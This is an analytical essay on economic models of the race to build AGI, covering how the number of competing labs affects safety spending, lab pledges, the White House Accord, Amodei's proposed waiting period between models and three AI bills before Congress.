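*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

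A simplified version with invented numbers shows the logic, though it leaves out the timing of AGI. Suppose a lab's chance of winning equals its share of everything the labs spend on speed. If the winner spent 20 percent of its resources on speed, its model has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. The winner earns 100 if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, every lab loses 100, including any that have quit the race.

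When each of n equal labs makes its best choice given the others' choices, it spends a fraction (n − 1)/(3n − 1) of its resources on speed:

| Labs | Spending on speed, and chance of disaster | Each lab's expected payoff | Payoff if it quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −20 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 | −25 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 | −27 |

More competitors make each lab less careful because a lab that speeds up can take winning chances from more rivals, and because its caution prevents a disaster only if it wins, which is less likely with more competitors. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' full model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts the pool toward speed and raises the risk.

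Their central condition is a critical market size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Firms in a smaller market can expect to gain from achieving it. In the invented example, the critical size is three labs. With four, each lab expects to lose 9, but a lab that quit would be worse off because the other three could still cause a disaster and it would have no chance of the prize. Firms race "because other firms are racing," Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. This could explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe while spending billions to go faster.

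In the full model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical size. With few competitors, a lab may put some of the extra resources into safety, so restricting chips could make a small group of labs more dangerous.

### Can one lab slow the others?

A convincing promise to go slower can make rivals slow down too. Suppose one of two labs in the example cuts its spending on speed from 20 to 10 percent. The other lab can now cut back and still be the likely winner. It also has more reason to be careful, because its own model will probably determine whether there is a disaster. Its best level of spending on speed falls to about 15.5 percent, and the chance of disaster drops from 20 to 13 percent. The first lab's expected payoff rises from 20 to 22, and its rival's rises to 38.

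But if the rival doesn't believe the promise and keeps spending 20 percent, the careful lab's payoff falls to 13. Once the rival has slowed down, the careful lab would also be tempted to break its promise, because quietly returning to 18 percent could raise its payoff from 22 to about 27. Rivals have reason to doubt any promise that a company can rewrite, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

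Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about one lab acting alone. Gan's model starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger along the way, by at least:

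N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the minimum reduction is about 8.3 percent a month. If one rule applied to all three labs, delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of just 0.25 percent, because none would fall behind a rival.

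These are Gan's results for three labs:

| Arrangement | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to the pace of the ideal common rule | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | 57% |
| Ideal common rule | 0.06% | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |

The ideal rule almost stops capability research, which lengthens the race from 18 months to 69. A rule that governments might accept is probably closer to the one in the last row.

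The numbers illustrate the argument but don't test it. The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. Gan therefore assumes that labs race hard and calculates how strong the competition must be to make them do so. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead, the ideal rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, a much smaller gain.

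Race models also differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that the danger arises once there are two competitors, but that adding more makes them less reckless. Polborn is also one of the three economists behind the 2026 model, which gives the opposite result. In the earlier model, players choose how far to push an unsafe activity that becomes disastrous beyond an unknown threshold, while in the later one they divide resources between speed and safety. Breaking up a large lab could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on which model is closer to the truth.

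The race may not be a prisoner's dilemma. In January 2026, Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, both said they would favor slowing down if everyone else did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that when the danger is high enough compared with the profits, two firms will each want to stop if the other stops. They then need a way to trust each other. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster.

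### Telling a race from a missed target

The race model and the aspiration model both predict that labs will hurry when a rival is close. They differ more clearly in these situations:

| Event | Race model | Aspiration model |
|---|---|---|
| The prize for being first grows | More deferral | Little change until managers raise their targets |
| A lab misses its own growth target, but no rival gains on it | Little change | More deferral |
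| A serious competitor enters, but the lab still meets its targets | More deferral in the 2026 model | Little change |
| A lab gets more spare computing power | Safer or riskier, depending on the number of labs | Less conflict over safety work |
| An incident reveals nothing new about the danger | No change | More safety work at first, then less |

OpenAI's "code orange" in October 2025 resembles the missed growth target, but it doesn't show which of the two models fits better, because Google was gaining users at the same time.

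The fall in AI share prices in November 2026 may provide a better test. If investors now expect the winner to earn less, the race model predicts that labs will hurry less. The aspiration model predicts more deferral at labs that miss their revenue or fundraising goals, unless their managers become afraid of failing altogether. The test is imperfect because the fall also leaves labs with less money for both speed and safety. Still, if a lab lengthened its safety tests after its valuation fell, and no incident explained the change, that would be good evidence for the race model.

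OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 fit either account. Its leaders may have learned from the July break-in that their models were more dangerous than they had thought, which would change a rational calculation. In that case, their caution should last as long as the danger does. If their caution fades while the models remain just as dangerous, the aspiration model explains the pauses better.

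### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. OpenAI supported the statement, and Altman said the company had helped shape the wording.

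The letter asks governments and companies to prepare for a slowdown, so it probably has little immediate effect on deferral. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which a company can sincerely believe while still shortening its upcoming tests.

Preparation could matter later, though. The tools would presumably include ways to check whether a rival had slowed down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when labs hide their newest models, because a lab can build a large lead before its rivals find out. But better monitoring doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, when firms only partly trust each other, faster information may lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

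### The White House Accord

Five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their leaders signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to put in place:

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- A team that makes sure those controls work.
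- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent board committee to oversee the results.

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and doesn't limit the speed of development or require companies to publish the audits. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the companies must form their safety teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, while minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before they have a common standard to apply.

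Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. To see how much the accord could help by increasing safety work, Gan raised the share of computing power each lab used for safety from 5 to 25 percent. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 54 percent. It would have fallen further, but the labs also increased capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving none of the computing power they had previously used for customers.

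This may underestimate audits. Labs in Gan's model don't overlook a danger or forget a promise, but in the aspiration model, managers neglect goals that nobody measures. An auditor who compared each test's planned and actual length could expose a quiet deferral as a failure, and the board committee would then have to respond. But the auditor may find it awkward to criticize the lab that hired it, and a critical report puts less pressure on the board if it stays private.

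### Amodei's plan and the case for a fixed wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside labs, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under the proposal a lab with a new model much stronger than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) calls this wait a speed limit on AI building AI and reports that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally.

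Most of the plan relies on judgment, since someone has to decide whether a test result is bad enough to stop a model. Suppose a safety committee meets three weeks after a model is finished. Three-quarters of the tests are complete, the results look good, and a rival launched a better model yesterday. The members can sincerely conclude that the remaining tests probably won't find anything. They may usually be right, which makes it easier to reach the same conclusion next time.

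A 60-day wait gives them nothing to dispute. It also removes the reward for deferral, because cutting a four-week test to one week wouldn't let the lab use the model any sooner. This is especially useful if labs are most tempted to defer when they are just short of a target. Outsiders can check two dates more easily than they can challenge an expert's opinion, and if the wait applies to every lab, no lab gains an advantage by openly skipping it.

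The same wait would also slow a faster lab more. If a lab builds a much stronger model every 180 days and can do nothing toward the next one during a 75-day wait, its cycle becomes 42 percent longer. If AI has shortened the cycle to 60 days, the same wait makes it 125 percent longer. A 14-day wait adds only 8 percent to the slower cycle and 23 percent to the faster one. Staff could do other useful work while waiting, so the real delays would be smaller.

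A fixed testing period before internal use would go further, because employees couldn't use a new model for any work until the period ended. Testers would have time to examine the model before it had access to company messages or source code. But neither rule would have prevented OpenAI's July break-in, which happened during a test.

### How a lab could game the wait

A lab could start the waiting period with an unfinished version of the model and keep training while it waited. The rule would have to restart the waiting period after any major change, and someone would have to decide which changes count as major.

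A lab might avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones. If the rule covered models at least 50 percent better than the previous model on some scale, three successive improvements of 20 percent would make a model 73 percent better without triggering the wait. Measuring each model against the last one that completed a wait would close this loophole, as long as the scale was hard to manipulate.

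"Helping to build the next model" is also hard to define. A lab might stop the new model from writing training code but let it summarize research papers or produce data to train another model. The most valuable uses happen inside the company, where outsiders can't see them without inspectors or reliable records.

A lab could obey the rule and still do little safety work. Managers might move testers to another project for most of the 60 days, since finishing early would gain nothing. They might also treat the 60 days as a maximum. If testers found something strange on day 58, managers could argue that the testers had already had the time the law required. Requiring the lab to complete a list of tests as well as wait would help with both problems, although it would bring back some arguments about judgment.

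A lab also keeps getting new chips while it waits. Gan assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months, so after a 75-day wait the lab would have about a third more. It could use the extra chips to make up some of the lost time.

A company's own 14-day wait gives employees a specific rule to cite when managers are in a hurry, but the company can shorten or abolish it. A wait required by law would be harder to change, particularly if the law didn't let officials grant exceptions whenever a lab said it was falling behind.

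### Three bills in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
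| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Evaluators inside labs, liability for harm to outsiders, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a dangerous model, but without binding standards the regulator might have trouble showing that a lab had done too little testing. The Act's effect would depend heavily on how willing officials were to use their power under pressure.

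The MONITOR Act would shift the burden of proof to the people who want to launch a model. A lab would need approval to release it, so an unfinished test would count against them. A requirement that applied only to releases could still miss dangers from models that a lab uses internally. The Act would also move the decision from the lab to officials, who may face pressure from the White House or from customers who want the model.

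The SAFE AI Act affects the incentives in a race most directly, because its liability rule would make developers pay when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This could help, since in Gan's model the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent when each lab takes full account of the danger it creates for the whole industry but still competes for the prize. Real liability would probably achieve less, because a company can't pay more than it has, and a lab near bankruptcy has little left to lose.

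The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which comes closest among the three proposals to Gan's common rule. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is as long as Gan's entire race. If AI progressed that quickly, they could start after the race they were meant to slow had ended.

None of the three is law. A new Congress, with Democrats in control of both houses, takes office in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

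### Who would gain from the rules?

Terry writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an agency has come to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) similarly asks who would benefit most from the rules.

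The objection that these rules would favor the leading labs is serious. A large lab can hire 50 people to handle audits and inspections, while a new competitor might have only 50 employees in total. The regulator would need experts, many of whom would come from the leading labs or hope to work there later. A compulsory wait could also protect a leader from a rival that was catching up quickly, and by the middle of 2026 Anthropic was earning much more than OpenAI.

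One reply is that the wait would burden its supporters. It applies to much stronger models, so frontier labs would bear most of the delay, and a small company using older methods might never have to wait. Congress could also exempt small developers from paperwork, let an agency outside the industry's influence choose the auditors, and publish the results. Whether the final law included these safeguards would be better evidence of regulatory capture than who first proposed it.

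Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. In the race model, a lab can therefore want regulation for selfish reasons and still be right that it would make everyone safer.

But in the same model, a market with fewer firms can be safer, so the model gives no grounds for dismissing Sacks's concern. A rule that drove out small competitors might reduce the danger while leaving customers with higher prices and a few companies with too much power. If Polborn's earlier model is more accurate, the rule might not reduce the danger either. Supporters of regulation would have a stronger case if their rules slowed the existing labs without making it harder for new ones to enter the market.

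Rules that bind only American labs could also help Chinese ones. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear losing the frontier to China if the United States slows down alone. The employees tried to address this in their letter by asking for an international effort, but Amodei's wait and the three bills would begin as American law. Gan assumes that the common rule binds every competitor. If a strong foreign lab kept racing, American labs would have the same reason to demand exceptions as each now has to hurry.
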